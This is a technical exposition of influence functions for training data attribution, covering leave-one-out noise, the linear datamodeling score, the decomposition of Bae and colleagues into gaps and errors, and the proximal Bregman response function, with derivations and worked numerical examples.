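Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". On their view, an attribution method should predict the distribution of retrained models, and its failure to predict a single run is not evidence against it. They show that common methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well, but this is an easy test because removing one example barely changes the distribution, so a prediction of no change would also come close. In a more informative test, they removed a group of training examples from a regression on concrete strength, and the retrained networks' outputs were closer to the predicted distribution than to the original one. However, they made that prediction by differentiating through the training run, not by using influence functions.

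They also prove that influence functions can arise from this kind of differentiation without convexity. The argument follows one training run, with its random choices held fixed, and asks how its parameters would change if the example had less weight. In continuous time, gradient descent on the downweighted objective Q follows

dθ/dt = −∇C(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ).

Let r be the derivative of the parameters with respect to ε at ε = 0. Differentiating both sides gives

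dr/dt = ∇L(z, θ) − H(θ) r.

So r stops changing when H r = ∇L(z, θ), that is, when r equals the influence function, H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). This holds even if the loss has many minima, because the calculation applies to whichever minimum the run reaches.

The conditions are easiest to see in a single direction with constant curvature h, where the example's gradient has a constant component g. Starting from zero,

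r(t) = (g/h)(1 − e^(−ht)).

If h is negative, r grows without limit, so the run must end at a local minimum rather than a saddle point, where the loss still curves downwards in some direction. If h is zero, r equals gt and also grows without limit unless g is zero, so the example's gradient must have no component along flat directions. If h is positive but tiny, r converges very slowly. After five units of training time, it reaches 99.3% of its limit for h = 1 but only 0.5% for h = 0.001. The theorem therefore requires every non-zero curvature at the minima to exceed some fixed positive number.

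The remaining conditions are that gradient descent approaches the minimum fast enough and that its step sizes shrink so the noise from random batches vanishes, but not so quickly that training stalls. The curvature must also change smoothly, which rules out the corners of ReLU. Under these conditions, r converges to the influence function, computed with a pseudoinverse that inverts the Hessian only in directions with curvature, plus a leftover part in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. In the concrete experiment, predictions from influence functions reached a correlation of about 0.9 with those from differentiating through training late in the run. The leftover part had little effect because the query's gradient had almost no component in the flat directions.

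The theorem drops the assumption of a unique minimum but still assumes that training converges, and engineers usually stop training before the parameters have converged along the flatter directions of the loss. The theorem also describes only a derivative, so estimating the effect of removing an example completely still requires a linear extrapolation from ε = 0 to 1/N.

A second theorem by Mlodozeniec and colleagues replaces the training run with an idealized distribution, in which the probability of a set of parameters falls exponentially as its loss rises. As this distribution concentrates on the global minima, shifting each model by its influence estimate gives the best approximation, among small, smooth shifts, to the distribution after a training example is removed. But the example must have the same loss at every global minimum, so that removing it doesn't favour some minima over others.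 Ordinary training also only resembles the process that leads to such a distribution.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once gives a larger effect to measure. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a standard test, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). An experimenter draws equal-sized random subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. The attribution method predicts each model's output on a query by adding up the scores of the examples in that model's subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over many queries. According to Park and colleagues, 100 to 500 trained models are enough to estimate it.

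For example, six training examples, A to F, might have scores of 5, 3, 1, 0, −2 and −4. A positive score means that removing the example should raise the loss on the query. An experimenter removes three examples at a time, retrains the model and records the query loss.

| Examples removed | Sum of their scores | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 8 | 0.52 |
| A, C, E | 4 | 0.55 |
| B, C, F | 0 | 0.50 |
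| D, E, F | −6 | 0.47 |

The scores predict that removing A, B and D will raise the loss most, but removing A, C and E does. The other two subsets are in the right order, and the Spearman correlation is 0.8. (Park and colleagues add up the scores of the examples that remain, which gives the same ranking in reverse.)

In the earlier case, the effects of single examples had a standard deviation of δ and the noise was 10δ, so the signal was a tenth of the noise. If there are 50,000 training examples and their effects add up, removing a random half changes the loss by an amount that varies between subsets with a standard deviation of √(50,000/4) × δ, or about 112δ. This signal is about 11 times the noise. With one run per subset, perfect estimates would have a correlation above 0.99 with the measurements.

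Some noise remains in real experiments. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a version of the test that trains several models on each subset and averages them. According to the paper, subsets with too small a share of the data give too little signal, while large ones take almost as much compute as full retraining. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) instead derives a correction for the remaining noise, which is possible because training noise adds to the variance of the retrained outputs but, on average, not to their covariance with the predictions.

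A high LDS is weaker evidence about single examples. In the table above, changing A's score to 3.9 and B's to 4.1 makes B the most influential example. The sums become 8, 2.9, 1.1 and −6, but their order stays the same, so the LDS does too. A real test has the same limitation, because a few hundred subsets can't determine 50,000 separate scores.

An example's effect can also depend on which other examples are present. If A and B are near-duplicates and the loss rises by 1 only when both are missing, the leave-one-out effect of A is zero. But when an experimenter removes a random half of the data, B is missing about half the time, so removing A raises the loss by about 0.5 on average. A score of 0.5 for A would improve the LDS even though it is wrong about removing A alone. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the LDS tests only sums of individual scores,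 which can miss interactions.

A low LDS doesn't prove that most of the scores are wrong, either. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* points out that one badly calibrated score can make the LDS low, because an extreme outlier dominates every sum that includes it.

Even so, the LDS results suggest that noise does not fully explain the poor record of influence functions. On standard image and language tasks, Park and colleagues found that their own method predicted the outputs of retrained networks much more accurately than estimators based on influence functions did. Both were tested against the same noisy retrained models, so the difference must come from the estimates.

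## Five sources of the gap between influence estimates and retraining

Since noise in the retraining runs doesn't explain all of the disagreement, some of it must come from the influence estimates. To find the sources, Bae and colleagues built a chain of training problems from leave-one-out retraining to the influence estimate. Each problem differs from the previous one in a single respect, so the distance between their solutions measures the effect of that change. The five distances are the warm-start gap, the proximity gap, the non-convergence gap, the linearization error and the solver error.

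Bae and colleagues use "gap" for the difference between correct solutions to two different problems, and "error" for the difference between an approximate and an exact solution to the same problem. For instance, a user might want to know what a network would be like if it had never seen a training example, or how the trained network would change if training continued without that example. These are different problems, so the difference between their solutions is a gap.

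### The three gaps

Leave-one-out retraining minimizes the downweighted objective Q(θ, ε) = C(θ) − ε L(z, θ) at ε = 1/N, starting from the original random parameters θ⁰. The *warm-start gap* is the difference between the result of this run and the result of minimizing the same objective from the trained parameters θˢ. Both runs would end at the same parameters if there were a single minimum, but a deep network has many minima, so they may not. For a quadratic loss, gradient descent ends at the minimum nearest to where it started.

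Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and two training examples with losses ½(a − 1)² and ½(b − 1)². Training from (0, 0) reaches (1, 1). If we remove the second example and retrain from (0, 0) (a cold start), training ends at (1, 0), because the remaining loss doesn't depend on b. If we instead retrain from (1, 1) (a warm start), the parameters stay there, because the remaining loss is already zero. The influence function also predicts no change, because the removed example's gradient is zero at (1, 1). Both the warm start and the influence estimate therefore leave b at 1, even though b moved from 0 only because of the second example.

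The *proximity gap* comes from damping. The warm start now minimizes

Q(θ, ε) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

which penalizes parameters for moving away from θˢ. If θˢ is a minimum, differentiating the solution with respect to ε gives the usual influence function with H + λI in place of H. A damped influence estimate is therefore a linear approximation to the solution of this penalized problem. In a direction with curvature h, the penalty reduces the movement to about h/(h + λ) of its original size, so it mostly suppresses movement in directions where h is much smaller than λ. Bae and colleagues point out that early stopping has a similar effect on quadratic losses, so the penalized solution resembles what gradient descent would reach in a limited number of steps.

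With the ordinary Hessian, this gap could be far larger. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a most negative eigenvalue of about −5 in experiments with a ResNet, where the regularization was on the order of 0.0001. Damping strong enough to offset that eigenvalue would shrink the movement to less than 17% of its undamped size, even in a direction with a curvature of 1.

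The *non-convergence gap* arises because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. If a warm start continues to minimize the training loss, much of the change in the network comes from the additional training and would have happened without removing anything. Bae and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the network's current outputs:

(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

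Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output on training input xᵢ, and D measures how far that output has moved from its value at θˢ. For squared error, D is half the squared distance. At ε = 0 the objective is minimized at θˢ, whether or not training had converged, so any movement away from θˢ comes from downweighting the example. The solution as a function of ε is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

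The estimate of a mean from 100 targets shows how large this gap can be. Its optimum was 3, and removing an example with target 6 shifted the optimum to 2.9697. If training had stopped early, at 2.5, a warm start without the example would still move towards 2.9697, a shift of +0.470, although removing a target of 6 ought to lower the estimate. The PBRF without damping gives 2.4646, a shift of −0.0354.

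Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in such cases, because the effect of training for longer is only a nuisance. They also tested a version of retraining that corrects for this effect. They continued training once with all the data and once without the example, and added the difference between the two sets of parameters to θˢ. On four datasets, the Pearson correlations between influence estimates and retraining ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 with ordinary warm starts and from 0.52 to 0.92 with the correction.

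This is good evidence that the extra training caused much of the mismatch. An equal shift in the query's loss across all runs can't explain it, because subtracting a constant leaves a correlation unchanged. Either the extra training moved the network so far that the same removal had a different effect on the query, or the subtraction also cancelled some random variation between runs.

"Gap" seems the right word for the effects of warm starts and non-convergence, because a user could sensibly want either of the two solutions. The word fits the effect of damping less well, because researchers add λ to make a matrix invertible, and few users would ask what happens to a network under a penalty of exactly that strength.

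### The two errors

For the *linearization error*, Bae and colleagues replace the network's outputs with a linear approximation around θˢ, the loss on those outputs with a quadratic one, and the loss on the removed example with its slope. The objective becomes, up to a constant,

½(θ − θˢ)ᵀ G (θ − θˢ) − ε ∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀ θ + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Setting its gradient to zero gives θ = θˢ + ε (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ), which is the repaired influence estimate. In the example of the mean stopped at 2.5, the linearized shift is −0.0350 instead of −0.0354. The approximation gets worse as ε grows or the response becomes more curved.

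The *solver error* arises because researchers approximate the inverse of G + λI with an iterative algorithm and stop it early. It does not involve a change of objective. For example, a simple solver might close a fraction h of the remaining distance to the answer at every step in each direction, where h is the curvature in that direction. After 1,000 steps, it would have recovered 63% of the answer where the curvature is 0.001 and 10% where it is 0.0001.

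This shortfall in the flat directions resembles extra damping. Bae and colleagues cite earlier work that found this effect in LiSSA, the solver they used, so the solver error partly overlaps with the proximity gap. They also explain that Koh and Liang found LiSSA more accurate than conjugate gradients, another solver, because the software used different damping strengths for the two.

### How large the terms are

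Bae and colleagues trained a network on all the data, chose 20 training examples at random and removed them one at a time. For each removal, they trained a separate network for every objective in the chain. The runs that began at θˢ lasted half as many epochs (passes through the data) as the original training. The cold start lasted one and a half times as many, so its training time equaled that of the original training plus one of these runs. It used the original batch order for the length of the original training. They measured each term as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training set.

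The models included fully connected networks with two hidden layers (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) and an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images. Concrete and Energy are small regression datasets, FashionMNIST contains small images of clothing, and Penn Treebank contains text. All the networks trained on MNIST except the autoencoder used only a tenth of the dataset. The damping strength was 0.01 for the transformer, a small two-layer language model, and 0.001 for the other models.

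| Model | Data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logistic regression | Diabetes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP | Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP | Energy | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
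| MLP | MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP | FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder | MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet | MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13 | MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20 | MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
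| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 10.668 | 6.520 | 5.032 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 7.530 | 5.956 | 2.864 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| VGG13 | CIFAR-10 | 8.410 | 6.279 | 6.031 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Transformer | Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The scale of the outputs differs between tasks, so the figures are comparable only within a row. For logistic regression, every term is zero to three decimal places, as the theory predicts.

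Bae and colleagues conclude that the three gaps dominate the mismatch in every network. This is correct for the gaps combined, which make up about 95% of the row's total for the transformer and over 99% for every other network, but not for each gap separately. The warm-start and non-convergence gaps exceed both errors in every network, while the proximity gap can be smaller than the solver error. For AlexNet on MNIST, the proximity gap is 0.001 and the solver error is 0.013. For Concrete, the figures are 0.002 and 0.017 if one computes influence with the ordinary Hessian. In that case, the "solver error" also includes the difference between H and G, because the linearized problem corresponds to G.

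The transformer is also the least reassuring case for the two errors, which together total 8.3, more than a quarter of its smallest gap. This tiny model is the only language model in the table.

The sum of the five sizes is only an upper bound on the actual distance between retraining and the influence estimate, because the changes can point in different directions and offset each other. For Concrete, the sum is 0.164, but the largest term, 0.082, equals the other four combined. From the table alone, the actual distance could therefore be anywhere from about zero to 0.164.

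The similar warm-start and non-convergence gaps for Concrete, Energy and MNIST suggest that such cancellation may occur. Each gap is a distance between two networks. The warm-start gap involves a network warm-started on the ordinary objective, and the non-convergence gap involves almost the same network, trained with a slight proximity penalty. If continued training moves that network to an unusual solution, both gaps include that movement. On MNIST, Bae and colleagues report 0.208 ± 0.732 for the warm-start gap and 0.211 ± 0.745 for the non-convergence gap. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a single run among the 20 with a distance of about 3.3 could account for most of each average.

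Training noise may also inflate the gaps. The table has no control in which two runs remove the same example and differ only in their randomness, so some of the distance between separately trained networks could be ordinary variation between runs. This noise affects the linearization error much less. At θˢ, the PBRF's output penalty has zero gradient for every training example, so the random choice of batch barely disturbs the start of the run.

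The small errors also don't by themselves show that influence functions approximate the PBRF accurately. Removing one example may barely change the PBRF, in which case estimating no change for every example would also give small errors. The errors have to be small compared with the change in the PBRF, and the table doesn't include the size of that change. Influence estimates also correlate well with the changes in loss that the PBRF predicts, which is better evidence of accuracy.

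### Linearization over a whole training run

Schioppa and colleagues give almost the opposite account. They examine five assumptions behind influence functions and argue that most of them, including convexity and an invertible Hessian, can be repaired. The exception is the assumption that the final parameters change roughly linearly with ε. Even with identical initialization and batches, the parameters of two runs on slightly different losses can diverge during training until a first-order approximation no longer describes the difference. They derived an upper bound on this divergence and tested it on ResNet and BERT. Influence functions predicted the change in parameters for a limited number of steps, then gradually became less accurate.

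Negative curvature is one way a small difference between two training runs can grow. With a learning rate of 0.001, a difference along a direction with a constant curvature of −5 grows by 0.5% per step and is about 147 times as large after 1,000 steps.

Both results can be correct because the two groups linearize different things. Bae and colleagues linearize the PBRF, whose penalties hold the network close to θˢ, where a linear approximation is most likely to be accurate. Schioppa and colleagues linearize the outcome of ordinary training on a changed loss, without these penalties. In the five-part decomposition, the divergence they describe would appear mostly in the gaps. A near-zero linearization error in the table therefore doesn't mean that a network's response to retraining is nearly linear.

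### What changes the size of each term

Bae and colleagues varied six factors, one at a time, in an MLP trained on a tenth of MNIST. Lengthening training from 100 to 9,000 epochs reduced the non-convergence gap, presumably because the leftover gradient shrank. Stronger weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy, which agrees with what Basu and colleagues found on Iris. Bae and colleagues suggest that weight decay makes the objective behave more like a strictly convex one.

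Widening the network from 16 to 8,192 units reduced the linearization error, in line with earlier findings that wide networks behave more like linear models. Basu and colleagues had found that influence estimates got worse with width. Both findings can be true if another error term grows with width, but the drop in linearization error is evidence against a poor linear approximation being the reason wider networks gave worse estimates.

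The two papers disagree more directly about depth. Bae and colleagues varied the number of layers from 1 to 15 and found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the terms, whereas Basu and colleagues had reported a large loss of accuracy by eight layers. But Basu and colleagues used layers only a few units wide, while Bae and colleagues used 1,024 units per layer, a width at which the linearization error is already small. Depth could make narrow networks much less linear and have little effect on wide ones.

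The measures also differ. Basu and colleagues correlated predicted with actual changes in loss, and Bae and colleagues measured distances between outputs. A shift that is the same for every removed example can add a lot to a distance without affecting a correlation, while a small change in the order of the examples can affect the correlation but add little to the distance. Epifano and colleagues found no effect of depth on the correlation, but they retrained only the last layer. The effect of depth is therefore unsettled, and a fair test would vary depth at several widths, retrain all the parameters and report both measures.

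Basu and colleagues defended warm starts partly because the resulting parameters were close to those from cold starts. This defence similarly conflicts with the decomposition, in which the warm-start gap is the largest term in eight of the 14 neural network rows. Small differences in parameters can produce large differences in outputs, so closeness in parameters is weak support for using warm starts as the ground truth.

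Removing a larger share of the training data sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap. The tiny linearization errors in the table are for removing single examples, so they don't apply to tests that remove large groups, such as the linear datamodeling score.

Increasing the damping λ reduces the solver error, because the matrix becomes easier to invert, and the linearization error, because the parameters stay closer to θˢ. But it also widens the proximity gap. With a large enough λ, both the PBRF and the influence estimate predict almost no change from removing any example, so they nearly agree. A small difference between them is therefore little evidence of accuracy unless λ is small enough for the PBRF to change when an example is removed.

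## The proximal Bregman response function

The non-convergence gap arises because continued training changes a network even if no example is removed. To exclude that change, Bae and colleagues defined the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which replaces the training loss with a penalty that the trained parameters θˢ already minimize. "Proximal" refers to a penalty for moving the parameters, and "Bregman" to a penalty for changing the network's predictions.

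### Bregman divergence

A convex function never falls below its tangents. The *Bregman divergence* from one point to another is the height of the function above the tangent drawn at the starting point. For the loss L(y, t) on an output y with target t, the divergence from the current output yˢ is

D(y, yˢ) = L(y, t) − L(yˢ, t) − ∇L(yˢ, t)ᵀ(y − yˢ),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the output. D is zero at yˢ and never negative elsewhere, because the common losses are convex in the output. Subtracting the tangent also removes the slope at yˢ. So even if further training would still lower the loss on an example, the divergence is flat at the current prediction.

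For squared error, L(y, t) = ½(y − t)², which expands around yˢ as

½(y − t)² = ½(yˢ − t)² + (yˢ − t)(y − yˢ) + ½(y − yˢ)².

The definition of D subtracts the first two terms on the right, which leaves D = ½(y − yˢ)². The target has dropped out.

For cross-entropy, y is a list of scores, one per class, which the softmax function converts into probabilities p. The loss is log Σₖ exp(yₖ) − Σₖ tₖyₖ, where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The target appears only in the second part. That part is linear in y, so subtracting the tangent removes it. What remains is

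D(y, yˢ) = Σₖ pˢₖ log(pˢₖ / pₖ),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities p are from the old ones pˢ.

The training loss falls as a classifier becomes more confident in the right answer, but the divergence rises when its prediction changes in either direction. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. Raising this to 0.95 lowers the training loss from 0.105 to 0.051 but raises the divergence from 0 to 0.021. Lowering the probability to 0.80 instead raises the divergence to 0.037.

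The targets cancel out of the divergence, so, as Bae and colleagues point out, minimizing it is equivalent to training on the same inputs with the network's own predictions as labels. If the network gives an image a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1, the image's new label is that mixture, whatever the original label was.

### The objective

The PBRF at ε is the set of parameters θ that minimizes

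(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalizes changes to the predictions on the training data. The second decreases as the loss on z rises, so minimizing the objective pushes the network to fit z less well. The third is the proximity penalty that corresponds to damping. It is needed because a large network's parameters can usually change in many ways without changing any of its training predictions, and the first term does not penalize those changes.

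At ε = 0, only the two penalties remain. Neither can be negative, and both are zero at θˢ, so θˢ is a global minimum. It is the only one because the third term is positive everywhere else. This argument doesn't use the gradient of the training loss at θˢ, so it holds whether or not training has converged, as Barez and colleagues note.

At ε = 1/N, which corresponds to removing z completely, the loss on z cancels. The divergence for z contains L(z, θ) with weight 1/N, and the second term subtracts it with the same weight. If y is the output on z, all that remains of z, apart from a constant, is

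−(1/N) ∇L(yˢ, t)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

This is a constant push that increases the error on z. The penalties on the other examples limit how far the network moves in that direction, because changing its prediction for z usually changes its predictions for them too.

A global minimum is less certain to exist when ε is nonzero. In a deep network, outputs can grow faster than the square of the parameters, so the ε-weighted term could in principle outweigh the proximity penalty far from θˢ, and the objective might have no global minimum. In practice, the PBRF is the nearby minimum that training from θˢ reaches.

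### Deriving the influence estimate

Three approximations turn this objective into one with a simple solution. Let Δ = θ − θˢ be the change in the parameters, and let yᵢˢ be the current output on example i.

First, replace the network's outputs with a linear approximation around θˢ:

f(θ, xᵢ) ≈ yᵢˢ + JᵢΔ.

Next, expand the loss on each output to second order:

L(y, tᵢ) ≈ L(yᵢˢ, tᵢ) + ∇L(yᵢˢ, tᵢ)ᵀ(y − yᵢˢ) + ½(y − yᵢˢ)ᵀBᵢ(y − yᵢˢ).

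The divergence subtracts the constant and linear parts, which leaves ½(JᵢΔ)ᵀBᵢ(JᵢΔ). Its average over the training set is ½ΔᵀGΔ, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

Finally, replace the loss on z with its slope at θˢ. Up to a constant, the objective is now

½ΔᵀGΔ − ε∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀΔ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖².

Its gradient is zero when (G + λI)Δ = ε∇L(z, θˢ), so the minimizer is

θ = θˢ + ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ).

This is the influence estimate with both repairs, the Gauss-Newton Hessian and damping.

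The preprint by Bae and colleagues omits the factor ½ from the expansion of the loss. Taken literally, that would double the first term and put 2G + λI in the solution. This looks like a notational slip, since they state the result with G + λI. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) includes the ½ in the same linearized objective.

The influence estimate exactly minimizes the linearized objective for any ε, because that objective is a bowl-shaped quadratic. Barez and colleagues also show, without linearization, that (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ) is exactly the derivative of the full PBRF at ε = 0. They assume that the outputs are twice continuously differentiable in the parameters, which, strictly speaking, rules out ReLU.

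Their derivation also shows why the matrix is G and not H. H is G plus a second term, the curvature of the outputs multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to them. In the PBRF, the divergence replaces the loss, and its slope is zero at θˢ, so the second term vanishes. Researchers adopted G because it has no negative eigenvalues, but it is also the exact curvature of the PBRF's prediction penalty at θˢ.

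What remains approximate is the step from ε = 0 to 1/N in the full PBRF. For a linear model with squared error and a single output, one can solve for the error:

PBRF shift = influence estimate / (1 − v), with v = (1/N) J(G + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ,

where J belongs to the removed example. This v is a damped version of the leverage in Cook's formula for deleting an observation. It is small when many other examples constrain the prediction for z, and the estimate is then accurate. It approaches 1 when the model has enough freedom to fit z separately and λ is small, and the estimate is then far too low. In a deep network, the curvature of the outputs adds further error.

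### An example with early stopping

In the earlier example of estimating a mean, there are 100 targets with an average of 3, and we remove a target of 6. Suppose training stopped early, at θˢ = 2.

Retraining to convergence without the target of 6 moves the estimate to 2.9697, a shift of +0.97. Finishing training on all the data would have moved it by +1, so removing the target accounts for only −0.03.

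The PBRF objective is

½(θ − 2)² − ε · ½(θ − 6)² + (λ/2)(θ − 2)².

Setting the objective's derivative to zero gives a shift of −4ε/(1 + λ − ε). G is 1 and the gradient on the removed example is 2 − 6 = −4, so the influence estimate is −4ε/(1 + λ). The results for ε = 1/100 are below.

| Damping λ | PBRF | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0404 | −0.0400 |
| 0.25 | −0.0323 | −0.0320 |

Because the outputs are linear and the loss is quadratic, the first two approximations are exact here. The remaining error comes from replacing the loss on the removed example with its linear approximation. Leaving out the factor ½ would give an estimate of −0.0200 at λ = 0, half the correct size.

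The PBRF shift of −0.0404 is larger than the −0.0303 from removal at convergence because the target of 6 is four units from the current estimate but only three from the optimum. It also differs from the shift produced by training without the example and stopping early. If gradient descent started at 0 and covered two thirds of the distance to 3, the same number of steps on the other 99 targets would have covered two thirds of the distance to 2.9697 and ended at 1.9798. That is a shift of −0.0202, which has the same sign as the PBRF shift but is half as large. The PBRF describes the effect of changing the trained model, and this can differ a lot from the effect of training without the example from the start.

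### How closely the estimates match in trained networks

Bae and colleagues tested influence functions on five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. They used influence functions to predict how each removal of training data would change the test loss, then correlated these predictions with the changes given by cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF.

| Influence estimates compared with | MLP | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
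|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBRF, Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PBRF, Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Warm start, Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Warm start, Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| Cold start, Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Cold start, Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

In every network, the influence function estimates have a much higher Pearson correlation with the PBRF than with either kind of retraining. For ResNet-20, the correlation is 0.81 with the PBRF, 0.02 with warm-start retraining and 0.09 with cold-start retraining.

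The Spearman correlations with the PBRF are less uniform. LeNet has a Pearson correlation of 0.93 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.52. This can happen when the estimates are accurate for a few removals with large effects but order the rest poorly. The LeNet estimates are therefore mediocre for ranking training examples, even when compared with the PBRF, which they are supposed to approximate.

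These correlations are also uncertain, because Bae and colleagues made only 20 removals per network. With 20 points, a correlation of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The interval for ResNet-20's 0.81 is about 0.57 to 0.92, which doesn't overlap the interval for its warm-start correlation, about −0.43 to 0.46. So chance is unlikely to explain the overall contrast, but the table can't reliably show which networks have better estimates.

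Choi and colleagues ran a larger test in which they removed random groups of examples from the training data of three models: 30% of the data for a logistic regression that separates dogs from fish, 10% for an MLP on MNIST and 1% for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They used 100 groups and 100 queries per model, and optimized the full, nonlinear PBRF for every group. The influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members.

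These sums ranked the groups accurately. Choi and colleagues also report R², which, unlike a correlation, falls if the predictions are on the wrong scale. They improved on the sums' R² for all three models.

Some of the error came from ignoring the curvature of the removed examples' own losses. When Choi and colleagues approximated this curvature and used it to rescale each group's estimate by a single number, the median R² rose to 0.891 for the logistic regression, 0.965 for the ResNet and 0.993 for the MLP. This rescaling is the same kind of correction as dividing by 1 − v in the linear model. Splitting each group into two clusters and rescaling them separately raised the median R² further, to 0.945 for the logistic regression and 0.975 for the ResNet.

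The errors also tended to be larger for groups whose members had very different effects on the query. In such a group, large positive and negative effects can nearly cancel, leaving the influence estimate close to zero, but the full PBRF also includes interactions between the removed examples. In the example of the mean, removing ten targets of 6 with λ = 0 gives a PBRF shift of −0.444, while the ten separate PBRF shifts add up to −0.404.

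The group results are stronger evidence than 20 single removals that the linear approximation orders the effects correctly. They are weaker evidence about the accuracy of individual examples' scores, because errors in those scores can cancel within a group.

### How the answer depends on λ

The PBRF is a family of functions, one for each value of λ. In a model with one parameter, λ scales every example's shift by about the same factor, so it barely affects how the examples rank. With more parameters, λ can change the ranking completely, because it damps movement most in the directions with the least curvature.

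Suppose a model has two parameters, and G has a curvature of 1 in the first direction and 0.001 in the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1), and training examples A and B have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). Apart from the factor 1/N, the influence of A is 1/(1 + λ) and the influence of B is 0.01/(0.001 + λ).

| Damping λ | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 5.000 |
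| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.099 |

At λ = 0.001, B is five times as influential as A, but at λ = 0.1, A is nine times as influential as B. Each ranking is correct for its own PBRF. Researchers have used both λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, so published analyses could differ in this way.

As λ grows without limit, (G + λI)⁻¹ approaches I/λ. The scores shrink towards zero, and their ranking approaches that given by the dot products of the training gradients with the query's gradient. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan describe this limit as plain gradient similarity in *Steering by Influence* (2026). They use influence scores to select the examples that best express a concept, in order to steer a language model towards it. They interpret the inverse curvature matrix as giving less weight to directions in which a small change would strongly alter the model's predictions on the reference data.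 An example therefore scores highly if it can promote the concept without disturbing much else. This correction weakens as λ increases.

The same value of λ can also damp one network more strongly than another. For cross-entropy, Barez and colleagues give the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores as diag(p) − ppᵀ. Its diagonal entry for a class with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. This part of G therefore shrinks as a classifier becomes more confident during training. A fixed λ then becomes a larger share of G + λI, unless the derivatives of the outputs grow enough to compensate.

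A larger λ makes it easier for influence estimates to agree with the PBRF, so users can't choose λ based on that agreement. They need a separate criterion, such as how far a real intervention would move the network.

### Is the agreement circular?

Bae and colleagues built the PBRF from modifications researchers had already made to the influence function. They started it at θˢ because the estimate uses the gradient there, added the proximity penalty because the estimate uses damping, and chose a prediction penalty that θˢ minimizes. The estimate therefore matches the derivative of the PBRF at ε = 0 by construction. One could object that the high correlations only show that the estimate agrees with an objective designed to fit it.

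The experiments are still informative despite this objection. The derivation guarantees agreement only for a small enough ε, and the experiments could have shown that 1/N was too large or that the solver was inaccurate. The results for LeNet and the small transformer suggest that the agreement isn't always close. The correlations are evidence of numerical accuracy in small networks.

They are not evidence that the PBRF is what a user wants to know. Almost any attribution score based on gradients has an objective that it approximates. For instance, drop the prediction penalty and minimize

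−ε L(z, θ) + ½‖θ − θˢ‖².

The derivative of the minimizer at ε = 0 is ∇L(z, θˢ), so the resulting influence score is the dot product of two gradients. Gradient similarity would therefore also agree closely with a response function of its own for small enough ε. Koh and Liang showed that this score can mistake harmful examples for helpful ones, so a matching objective can't establish that a score is useful, and the case for the PBRF has to rest on its particular objective being sensible.

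The PBRF is arguably a useful quantity to estimate, because a user who has a trained model may care about that model more than about others that training could have produced. The PBRF describes how that model would change if its fit to one example were weakened and the rest of its behaviour were mostly preserved. Bae and colleagues also argue that most of the uses that motivate influence functions don't require the exact result of leave-one-out retraining.

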